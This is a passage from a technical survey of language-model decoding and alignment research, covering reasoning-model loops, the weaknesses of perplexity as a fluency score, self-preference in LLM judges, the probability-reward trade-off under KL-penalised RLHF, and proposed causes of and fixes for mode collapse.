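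Sharpening also has a limit on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied Karan and Du's sharpening method to Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH-500 it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. The baseline already used a moderately low temperature, which may be why the gain was smaller than Karan and Du's. With eight attempts per problem, sharpening solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once and ordinary sampling solved 408, so sharpening mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

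On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, sharpening did not consistently help, and degeneration returned. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also let the base model write almost everything, but substituted a token from the model trained with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain on AIME. Using the base model's top choice at those points, after the same opening word, recovered much less. On these problems, reinforcement learning therefore did more than make the base model's most probable choices more frequent.

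### Degeneration in current models

Degeneration has become rarer in ordinary chat models, but it has returned in models that write out long reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on AIME problems and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token phrase appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures. Among those trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, one with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses and one with 32 billion in 37%. Several instruction-tuned models without long reasoning rarely looped.

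Smaller models often looped far more than the models that taught them. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%. A student that learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

Greedy decoding can make a student model repeat itself even when its teacher usually makes progress. Suppose the teacher takes the next step in a proof 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The student can't distinguish the correct step from four others, so it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is now the most probable single choice, even though the student still gives a 70% probability to attempting a new step. Greedy decoding restates the fact every time, and the repetition then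 makes further repetition more probable.

A higher temperature largely removes the loops, but the student still takes longer than the teacher to reach an answer. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. Their proposed explanation comes from small models trained on an artificial path-finding task, and they caution that real reasoning is more complicated.

Loops also occur outside mathematics. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) examines what models write under unusual conditions, without a topic or the usual chat formatting. It found degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs overall, 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. In *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) also report frequent repetition and dull vocabulary in open-ended writing, and propose correcting the probabilities before each token is drawn.

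Software for running language models still includes penalties for repeated tokens and an option to block repeated phrases. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) points out that these controls can't distinguish the start of a loop from harmless reuse, such as a line break in a chat. When they are strong enough to prevent long loops, they often suppress necessary tokens and make the output less varied.

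## Reference likelihood as a score for text

Many researchers use a model's probabilities to grade existing text, although searching for the most probable text gives poor results. They compute the text's perplexity under a fixed model and treat a low value as a sign of fluency. The method takes little compute and needs no human raters or reference answers. It is common in studies of conditioning, which means making a model write about a given subject or avoid one. Perplexity is supposed to reveal bad writing, which a conditioned model may produce even when it stays on the subject.

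### Perplexity as a measure of fluency

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, computed the perplexity of 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles under a large version of GPT-2. Most passages of fewer than 25 tokens had values between 100 and 1,000, and longer passages had lower ones. If perplexity measured quality, the values should have been similar.

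Two sentences about Nero had perplexities of 77 and 188 when scored separately, but 61 when scored together, because the first sentence gives the model context for predicting the second. Such differences in length are common. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues, 2026), human texts averaged about 135 tokens, while some models averaged up to 250 when they wrote abstracts from titles. Length alone would give the models' texts an advantage in perplexity.

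Wang and colleagues then damaged the passages by repeating their last few tokens:

| Repetition added at the end | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | |
| Last token, once | 235 | 70% |
| Last token, 12 times | 35 | 0.4% |
| Last 10 tokens, once | 36 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens, 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

Repeating a single token raised the perplexity of most passages, as it should with a good measure. The average still fell because a few passages with very high perplexity dominated it. Longer repetitions lowered the perplexity of nearly every passage.

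An 80-token passage with a perplexity of 30 has a log-probability of −272. Appending 120 tokens that the model predicts almost with certainty barely changes the log-probability, but the average now runs over 200 tokens, so the perplexity drops to 3.9. The damaged text scores better because the added tokens carry almost no information but still count in the average.

Perplexity is also too sensitive to punctuation. Removing only the last punctuation mark, a change few readers would notice, raised average perplexity from 169 to 280 in a version of the test without the length filter.

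Averaging can also hide serious errors. Suppose a 1,000-token text contains one wrong digit that may ruin the whole calculation, and the model gives that digit a probability of one in a million. The digit adds 13.8 nats to the total but only 0.0138 to the average, so perplexity rises by 1.4%.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about choosing between models. It covers a wide class of language models that are given a string of zeros and ones to copy. If a model confidently copies arbitrarily long beginnings of some endless string, it copies some other long strings wrongly, even though its perplexity on the correct copy is almost as low. The experiments used a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings grew, the model became less likely to produce the final 1, while the perplexities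 of the two strings converged.

### A test on conditioned models

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested how well perplexity measures fluency in conditioning studies. They used prompts, fine-tuning and direct changes to internal activations to steer eight models' writing toward 60 concepts, such as carrots. A 32-billion-parameter model rated the fluency of each continuation from 0 to 2, and its ratings exactly matched human ratings in about 85% of the cases people checked. They computed perplexity with a separate 13-billion-parameter model.

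Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. Five of their example continuations show why:

| Continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A statement about London's population | 14.41 |
| A fairy-tale opening about a rabbit that dreamed of the sun | 17.47 |
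| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The only broken text has the lowest perplexity, and a very simple text has the next lowest. A short, correct sentence that puts "carrot" in an unusual place has the highest. Similarly, fine-tuned models often had high perplexity because they wrote in a more original and ornate style.

A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. The correlation was this high partly because changing the activations often made models repeat the concept endlessly, which lowers the ratio. But a list of unrelated words would get a perfect score, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would detect subtler damage.

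### What the score still detects

Perplexity does rise when text is garbled. When Wang and colleagues removed all punctuation, average perplexity rose from 169 to 690. Text that Holtzman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2's full distribution often drifted into nonsense, and it also had higher perplexity than human writing.

A cleaner test is to change the order of a text's sentences, which leaves its words, length and repetition as they were. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, did this with two explanations of the same automated credit decision. One listed the factors in nearly identical sentences, and the other connected them in a narrative. The perplexities under Llama-3.1-8B were:

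| | Original order | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| List of factors | 4.65 | 6.49 |
| Connected narrative | 15.10 | 22.89 |

Shuffling raised perplexity by 40% for the list and 52% for the narrative, so the score reflected the disorder in both. But the shuffled list still had a much lower perplexity than the unshuffled narrative. The list's first sentence alone had a perplexity of 491, and the value fell with each added sentence because each one reused the same template.

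This is a single pair of texts, but it suggests that perplexity is useful for comparing a text with a damaged version of itself, which removes many of the distortions that remain when comparing different kinds of text. A very high value can also be a reason to look at a text more closely, although short or original texts will cause false alarms. A low value doesn't rule out loops or empty phrases.

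Cedro and Martens try to correct for repetition by dividing the squared share of distinct word pairs by the logarithm of perplexity. The narrative then scores 0.31 and the list 0.25.

### Reference probabilities as a filter for preference data

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, use likelihood to choose training data for DPO. A pair of chosen and rejected answers teaches little if the two are about equally good. Their filter computes each answer's average log-probability per token under the SFT model and keeps the pair if

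| log π_ref(chosen) / length − log π_ref(rejected) / length | ≥ δ

At δ = 1, the filter keeps a pair only if one answer's perplexity is at least 2.7 times the other's; at δ = 2, the ratio must be at least 7.4. It keeps such a pair whether the rater chose the more probable answer or the less probable one. The rater still decides what the policy learns to prefer, so the filter doesn't directly favour probable text.

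Diwan and colleagues applied it to UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 pairs with quality scores from GPT-4. Pairs with a larger gap in reference probability tended to have a larger gap in GPT-4's scores. Llama 3 8B scored 7.40 on MT-Bench, a benchmark that GPT-4 grades, after training on all pairs, and 7.80 after training on the 31% that passed the filter at δ = 2. Mistral 7B improved from 6.96 to 7.13 with 70% of the pairs, but stricter filters brought almost no gain.

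It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from choosing better pairs. The comparison was with the full dataset, and a random subset of the same size might also have helped. Rafailov and colleagues found that weakly penalised DPO runs often peak after a quarter of the data, and the penalty here was weak (β = 0.01). The filter may also select for differences in length, since short answers tend to have a higher perplexity per token.

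### Comparing distributions with MAUVE

A score for single texts can't reveal whether a model gives the same answer every time. In the four-joke example, the policy that always tells the first joke has the lowest perplexity under the reference model. *MAUVE* (2021), by Pillutla and colleagues, introduced a measure that compares a collection of human texts with a collection of model texts:

1. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
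2. A clustering program sorts the texts into groups. P is the distribution of human texts over the groups, and Q is the distribution of the model's texts.
3. For many values of λ between 0 and 1, compute the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q.
4. For each mixture, compute KL(Q‖R), which reflects text that the model produces too often, and KL(P‖R), which reflects text that it produces too rarely.
5. Convert these pairs of numbers into a curve and measure the area under it. The area is 1 if the two distributions match and approaches 0 as they move apart.

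The mixtures keep the divergences finite. Suppose people tell the four jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the model generates only the first. The forward KL, KL(P‖Q), is then infinite. An equal mixture R of the two distributions has shares of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, so KL(Q‖R) is 0.36 and KL(P‖R) is 0.19.

MAUVE measures how close the distribution of generated text is to that of human writing, not to that of the reference model. It can't grade a single answer, and it needs suitable human text. Macocco and colleagues decided against it because collecting human text for every concept, context and style would have been complicated and expensive. Resemblance to human text also isn't always the goal. An assistant that answers more clearly than the people whose writing was collected may score lower as a result.

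### Judges that favour familiar text

Many developers now use a language model to judge answers. The judge can follow instructions about what counts as quality, but it may still favour text to which it assigns high probability.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared eight LLM judges with human voters on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. Three of the others slightly undervalued their own answers.

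Wataoka and colleagues suspected that the judges were responding to low perplexity, because a model's own answers tend to be predictable to it. They tested this on six open models by grouping pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. Most did so about equally whether or not one of the answers was their own. Newer Llama models also favoured predictable answers more than people did.

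They conclude that self-preference is fundamentally a preference for familiar text. However, they show the effect only in graphs, without stating its size as a number, and they could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by subtracting a more reliable set of scores from the judge's. In Wataoka and colleagues' data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs that included one. The remaining 12% may contain many close calls, which would make the bias look larger than it is.

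*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) measures the effect of likelihood more directly, by subtracting human scores from a judge's scores and correlating the difference with the likelihood of the text. Judges based on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B both overrated probable sentences when scoring models' data descriptions and grammar corrections.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter judge that compared answers in different languages. The correlation between the judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation in preference. The judge also favoured English over Chinese answers when the difference in perplexity was the same.

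In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open models. Holding the family of the answer fixed, they found that judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Adding the judge's likelihoods to the analysis reduced the estimated effect by 61%. They describe this as an association, not a causal effect. Answer order was a bigger problem, since swapping the answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs.

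Familiarity doesn't seem to explain all self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs had passed tests whose true results were known. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs on 38% of the tests they had failed, compared with 2% for programs by unrelated models. Part of this gap may exist because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. But on tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, GPT-5 was 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program as the other model's.

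For nine open judges, Pombal and colleagues could also account for perplexity. They looked at the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity under each judge. If familiarity fully explained why judges are lenient towards their own outputs, they should be about equally lenient towards other models' outputs in this group. In programming, they were 1.48 times as likely to excuse their own failures as other models' failures, but the ratio was only 1.03 in medical conversations and 0.94 in instruction following.

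The programming result therefore counts against Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, although perplexity still varies within a quarter. The estimates for the less predictable quarters are too imprecise to test that explanation, with one confidence interval for programming running from 0 to 44.

### Reward and reference likelihood in aligned models

Judging a model by its likelihood under an earlier version of itself raises a further problem, because training with a KL penalty links that likelihood to the reward. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, derive the link in four steps from the formula for the optimal policy π*:

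1. Take logarithms. For every answer, log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.
2. Draw N answers from π* and average both sides. If L is their average log-probability under the reference model and R is their average reward, the right side becomes L + R/β − log Z.
3. The left side is the average log-probability of the policy's own samples. For a large sample it is almost certainly close to −H, where H is the policy's entropy. This is the idea behind the typical set, applied to a collection of answers instead of a long sequence. The probability of missing −H by ε or more is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of log π*(y).
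4. Therefore L + R/β ≈ log Z − H, and the right side is a constant for any given policy.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives R ≈ β(log Z − H) − βL. On this line, a sample whose average log-probability is one nat higher has an average reward lower by β.

In the joke example with a reward of 1 for the fourth joke and β = 1, log Z is 0.16 and H is 1.36, so the constant is −1.20. A large sample has an average log-probability of about −1.43 and an average reward of about 0.23, which add up to −1.20.

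Tan and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models, meet the conditions for this result. They also show that the probability of a large miss shrinks exponentially as N grows, much faster than the bound in step 3.

### A correlation that changes sign

To look for the trade-off in practice, Tan and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 7B that others had trained with RLHF to be helpful. They also had access to the reward model from that training and the model from before it. They generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts under 25 sampling settings, combining several sampling methods with five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5.

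Across the 50,000 single answers, those with a higher log-probability under the earlier model tended to have a higher reward (rank correlation +0.38). Tan and colleagues then resampled the answers from each setting into 2,000 large collections and compared the collections' averages. Among the collections, a higher average log-probability went with a lower average reward (correlation −0.93). Higher temperatures produced less probable answers and higher average rewards.

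A reversal of this kind is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship among individuals differs from the relationship among groups. Four invented answers are enough to produce it:

| | Log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature, first answer | −100 | 0 |
| Low temperature, second answer | −60 | 4 |
| **Low temperature, average** | **−80** | **2** |
| High temperature, first answer | −120 | 1 |
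| High temperature, second answer | −80 | 5 |
| **High temperature, average** | **−100** | **3** |

At each temperature, the more probable answer has the higher reward, and the correlation between probability and reward across all four answers is +0.76. But on average, the high-temperature answers are less probable and have higher reward. Averaging removes the differences between answers at the same temperature, leaving only the effect of temperature.

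Both correlations can therefore be correct, because the positive one relates to differences in reward between individual answers and the negative one to differences in reward between sampling settings.

### What the trade-off says about quality

Tan and colleagues call their result a trade-off between probability and quality, but they measure quality by the reward model's score. The derivation works for any reward, including a bad one. If the fourth joke's extra point came from a bug in the reward model, the two averages would still add up to −1.20. The ideal policy for the reward that Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed would satisfy the same equation. The trade-off therefore can't show that improbable answers are better, or that the reward measures anything worth having.

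Tan and colleagues also stress that the trade-off arises from typicality, whatever the relationship between probability and reward among single texts. The equation does hold regardless, but it doesn't by itself produce a negative correlation. In large samples from one policy, L and R each stay close to a fixed value, so the samples all fall near the same point on the line. The small differences that remain between independent samples have the same correlation as single texts do, which may well be positive.

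In the Llama 2 experiment, the movement came from the sampling settings. Each setting changes the distribution of answers, and with it the constant in the equation. The four jokes show that the outcome then depends on which answers the reward favours. Each cell gives the average log-probability under the reference model, followed by the average reward:

| Optimal policy at β = 1 | Very high temperature | Temperature 1 | Temperature near 0 |
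|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth joke earns 1 | −1.51, 0.25 | −1.43, 0.23 | −0.92, 0 |
| First joke earns 1 | −1.51, 0.25 | −1.13, 0.64 | −0.92, 1 |

Lowering the temperature raises likelihood and reduces reward, as in the experiment, when the reward favours the least probable joke, but it raises both when the reward favours the most probable one. The equation holds at temperature 1 in both rows. The correlation of −0.93 therefore describes one model, one reward and a range of settings, and other rewards could give a different sign.

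The evidence is also weaker than the figure of 50,000 collections implies, because the correlation in effect compares 25 settings. Each setting's 2,000 collections each contain 200,000 draws from the same 2,000 answers, so their averages are nearly identical. Length may also contribute to the correlation, because the log-probabilities are totals for whole answers and reward models sometimes score longer answers higher.

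Tan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.97 for a Mistral 7B model trained with DPO. For this model, they derived the reward from the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the earlier one. An answer that is less probable under the earlier model therefore gets a higher reward unless its probability under the trained model also falls, so part of the negative correlation is built into the measure.

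The Llama 2 result is still a practical warning for anyone who grades an aligned model by its earlier version's probabilities. Choosing the sampling setting with the highest likelihood would have meant accepting a low reward. No person rated the answers, so we don't know whether readers would have liked them less.

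## How training turns a taste for the familiar into sameness

Language models that grade text often give higher scores to answers they assign high probability, and the people whose ratings train reward models may also favour answers that feel familiar. If so, the reward contains a bonus for text that is probable under a base model, and training with a KL penalty will concentrate the policy on the most familiar of several equally good answers. This is one explanation of mode collapse. Others attribute it to the training objective and apply even without human ratings.

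### Raters who prefer typical text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily read statements as truer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, infer that people who compare a chatbot's answers will favour conventional ones, and they call this typicality bias. They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has a noise term, which is the same for every answer to a prompt and so makes no difference.)

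To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

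At α = 0.57, if the average log-probability of one answer's tokens is one nat higher than the other's, its odds of winning the comparison rise by a factor of 1.8. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

They also checked four other preference datasets against five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54 to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. This is weaker evidence because they didn't control for correctness, and better answers may simply be more probable. The labels in one of the datasets also came from GPT-4 rather than people.

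Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in quality. A badly organised answer may be both less helpful and less probable, in which case α would overstate raters' taste for the typical. Longer texts also tend to have lower perplexity, so if raters like longer answers, part of that preference would end up in α too.

### From a slight preference to a dominant answer

The effect on training follows from the formula for the optimal policy, π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The bonus contributes a factor of exp(α · log π_ref(y) / β), which is π_ref(y) to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the π_ref(y) already in the formula gives

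π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(y)/β )

For answers of equal merit, the last factor is the same, so the policy raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescales them. With α = 0.57, the four equally good jokes come out as follows:

| | Power | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Fourth joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
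| Optimum at β = 1 | 1.57 | 48% | 31% | 16% | 5% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 2.14 | 55% | 30% | 12% | 3% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 6.7 | 87% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.008% |

If the raters were unbiased, the jokes would keep their odds of 4:3:2:1 at every β. In this model, the penalty limits the effect of the raters' bias, so weakening it produces more sameness. This counts against blaming the penalty for dull output and proposing to relax it. However, even a very strong penalty can only bring the power back down to 1.

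Karan and Du sharpened a base model with the same operation, which helped on mathematics problems with one right answer. Here the sharpening is a side effect, and it suppresses jokes that are just as good as the one it promotes.

A better joke can still win, but the raters' bias increases the margin it needs. The fourth joke becomes as common as the first when its true merit is higher by (α + β) · log 4. At β = 0.1 that margin is 0.93, compared with 0.14 if the raters were unbiased. As β approaches zero, the margin falls toward 0.79 with biased raters and toward zero with unbiased ones.

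These percentages only illustrate the mechanism, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. If the raters' bonus is 0.57 times the average, the power among answers that are all L tokens long is 1 + 0.57/(βL). For 200-token answers, that is 1.03 at β = 0.1 and 3.9 at β = 0.001. Typicality bias would then matter little under a strong penalty but a lot under the very weak ones that some developers use.

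The derivation also uses the same model to measure what raters find typical and to serve as the reference model. In RLHF the reference is usually the SFT model, so the optimum multiplies the SFT model's probability by the base model's probability to the power α/β. The two models may give their highest probability to different jokes.

### A target that is narrow to begin with

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, need no assumption about raters. They compare two answers under the optimal policy:

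log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

Under the optimal policy, the ratio of two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards divided by β. If two answers are equally probable under the reference model and one earns 0.1 more reward, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes it e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as probable as the other. A learned reward model hardly ever gives two good answers exactly the same score, so with such a weak penalty the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one answer, even if the difference in score is noise.

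When a program checks the answers, every correct answer gets a reward of 1. The optimal policy therefore keeps the reference model's odds between any two correct answers at every β, as in the example of the four jokes.

If the rarer of two answers earns the higher reward, they are equally likely at exactly one value of β. For a fourth joke that is a quarter as likely as the first under the reference model but earns 1 more, that value is 1/log 4, or 0.72. The first joke is more common when β is higher, and the fourth when it is lower. For each to keep at least a tenth of their combined probability, the difference in reward must be within 2.2β of the difference that makes them equally likely. At β = 0.001, that is within 0.0022.

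*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives what looks like the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It argues that every answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some probability at the optimum. That is true, but by this standard a joke that appears once in 12,500 requests counts as preserved. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as varied only if all its high-reward answers have high probability, which is closer to what a user would notice.

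### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) had already made a related argument about opinions in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, a policy that only maximises reward gives the first answer every time. They want the policy to reproduce the split, and they show that the KL penalty generally won't achieve this, because the optimal policy multiplies people's preferences by the reference model's probabilities.

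Xiao and colleagues give the example of a request to suggest a drink. Suppose people prefer tea to coffee by 60 to 40, the reward model matches this preference exactly, and the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time. At β = 1, the weights are 0.9 × 0.4 for coffee and 0.1 × 0.6 for tea, so the trained model suggests coffee 86% of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model gives one answer almost no probability, and the trained model almost never produces it, even though some people prefer it.

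For evidence, they drew pairs of answers and compared the answers' probabilities under the reference models for Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, one answer had nearly all the combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is responsible, since each added token lowers a text's probability.

A paragraph's low probability under the reference model is weak evidence that it expresses a minority opinion. The model can recommend tea in thousands of different wordings, each very improbable. One particular paragraph about coffee may be a million times as probable as one about tea, even if the model recommends tea half the time.

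To remedy this, they replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the optimal policy proportional to exp(r(y)) and so matches the reward model's preferences exactly. This change also removes the defence against nonsense. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty, and some of its output did not read as natural language.

Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to answers whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and apply the KL penalty to the rest. The mismatch with the reward model's preferences, measured as a KL divergence over pairs of answers, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

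### Changing the reward to widen the target

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation or MARA, works on each batch of sampled answers:

1. Set a threshold for a good answer. With a checking program it can be a fixed number, and with a reward model it can be a high percentile of the batch.
2. Among the good answers, pick the one with the highest probability under the reference model as the anchor, z.
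3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ). Leave the other rewards alone.
4. Train as usual.

The extra reward exactly cancels the reference model's preference for the anchor. At β = 0.1, the second joke gets a bonus of 0.029, the third 0.069 and the fourth 0.139. The optimal policy then produces each of the four jokes a quarter of the time.

The first test of MARA was a task with only two right answers. Qwen2.5-3B had to print either 1 or 2 at random, and both earned a reward of 1. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up printing a single number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With MARA, many runs printed both numbers about equally often and were just as accurate.

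They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model and tested it on creative questions, using a different reward model as judge. RLOO, like GRPO, is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Training | Reward on the test | Distinct kinds of answer | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
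| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The gain in reward is clearer than the gain in variety. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, and no method recovered the untrained model's diversity of meaning. In a third test, on drug design, MARA found 4 to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than a standard method did, and the range of chemical structures was about the same.

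MARA's correction has a weakness that these tests were not designed to detect. Under the ordinary penalty, the one-in-a-million string of nonsense needs 12.9 × β more reward than the first joke to become equally common. If the nonsense passes the threshold, MARA adds exactly that amount, and at the optimum the nonsense is as common as each of the jokes. This may rarely occur, because training can only reward strings that the policy samples. But the method relies on bad answers failing the threshold, and much of the argument for a KL penalty is that reward models can't be relied on to give bad answers low scores.

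### A lead that grows during training

The explanations so far describe the policy that training would produce if it worked perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) examines how the policy changes during training. A policy learns from the answers it samples, so answers it already gives often get more updates than equally good answers it rarely gives.

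For an idealised policy with one adjustable score per answer, they derive the rate at which the odds between two answers change:

d/dt log( p₁ / p₂ ) = p₁ · a₁ − p₂ · a₂

Here p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Suppose a policy gives one right answer 30% of the time, another right answer 20%, and a wrong one 50%. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.5 and both right answers have an advantage of 0.5. The more common right answer gets a push of 0.15 and the other gets 0.10. If training follows this equation until the wrong answer is down to 1%, the more common right answer goes from 1.5 times as likely as the other to about 4.8 times as likely, even though both earn the same reward.

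Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, even when rewards are equal. Their equation supports this only while the policy still gives some answers with lower rewards, because when all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the odds don't change.

The claim also needs qualifying when there is a KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues write that the penalty only opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning. In their idealised setting, however, any positive penalty weight β gives the objective a single optimum, where the odds between the two right answers are the same as under the reference model. But recovery can be slow, because the force that restores a neglected answer is proportional to β and to how often the policy still gives that answer. With a weak penalty, a run may end long before the balance returns.

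A small experiment shows the effect without a language model. An agent moved through a grid to one of two goals with equal rewards. There were 35 paths to one goal and 7 to the other. If all paths were equally likely, the agent would reach the first goal 83% of the time. It found both goals early in training, but after training with GRPO it went to the first nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus.

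The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides an answer's reward by its current probability. In practice, the program estimates that probability by counting how often the answer occurs in a group of samples. If 12 of 16 samples are the first joke and 4 are the fourth, their rewards are divided by 0.75 and 0.25, so if the two rewards were equal, the rarer joke's becomes three times as large. Without a KL penalty, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to the answers' original rewards.

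Sinha and colleagues tested this on puzzles with a known list of valid solutions, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and a KL penalty throughout. Ordinary GRPO found 16% of the valid causal diagrams, 32% of the valid block structures and 10% of the valid logical expressions. With the correction, it found 44%, 90% and 61%. The gain depends on the settings. On the causal diagrams, the 44% came from the best of the 15 combinations they tried, and groups of four samples gave only 18%.

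The method depends on identifying when two samples are the same answer, which is easy for diagrams but hard for essays. If every essay in a group counts as different, they all have the same frequency, and the correction does nothing to make them more varied.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The accounts make different predictions about equally good answers:

| Cause | Odds between equally good answers | Effect of a weaker penalty | Needs biased raters |
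|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias | Steeper than the reference model's | Steeper still | Yes |
| Shape of the optimum | The same as the reference model's | None | No |
| Feedback during training | Steeper the longer training lasts | Less resistance to the drift | No |

Typicality bias and the algorithmic causes don't exclude each other, and Zhang and colleagues say the bias makes the algorithmic causes worse. They also claim that it would cause mode collapse even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. Xiao and colleagues similarly say that the KL penalty distorts the outcome even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Both can be right, since each group assumes away a different fault and finds that another remains.

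Training with a checking program is the most useful test of whether typicality bias explains sameness, because the program doesn't favor familiar wording. According to *SAGE* (2026), a growing body of evidence indicates that such training mostly sharpens what a model already does instead of finding new solutions. Typicality bias can't explain that. *SAGE* also reports that weakening or replacing the usual KL penalty can increase the share of problems a model solves at least once in several attempts, though often with unstable training, reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt. Weaker penalties therefore don't always lead to more sameness outside the model with biased raters.

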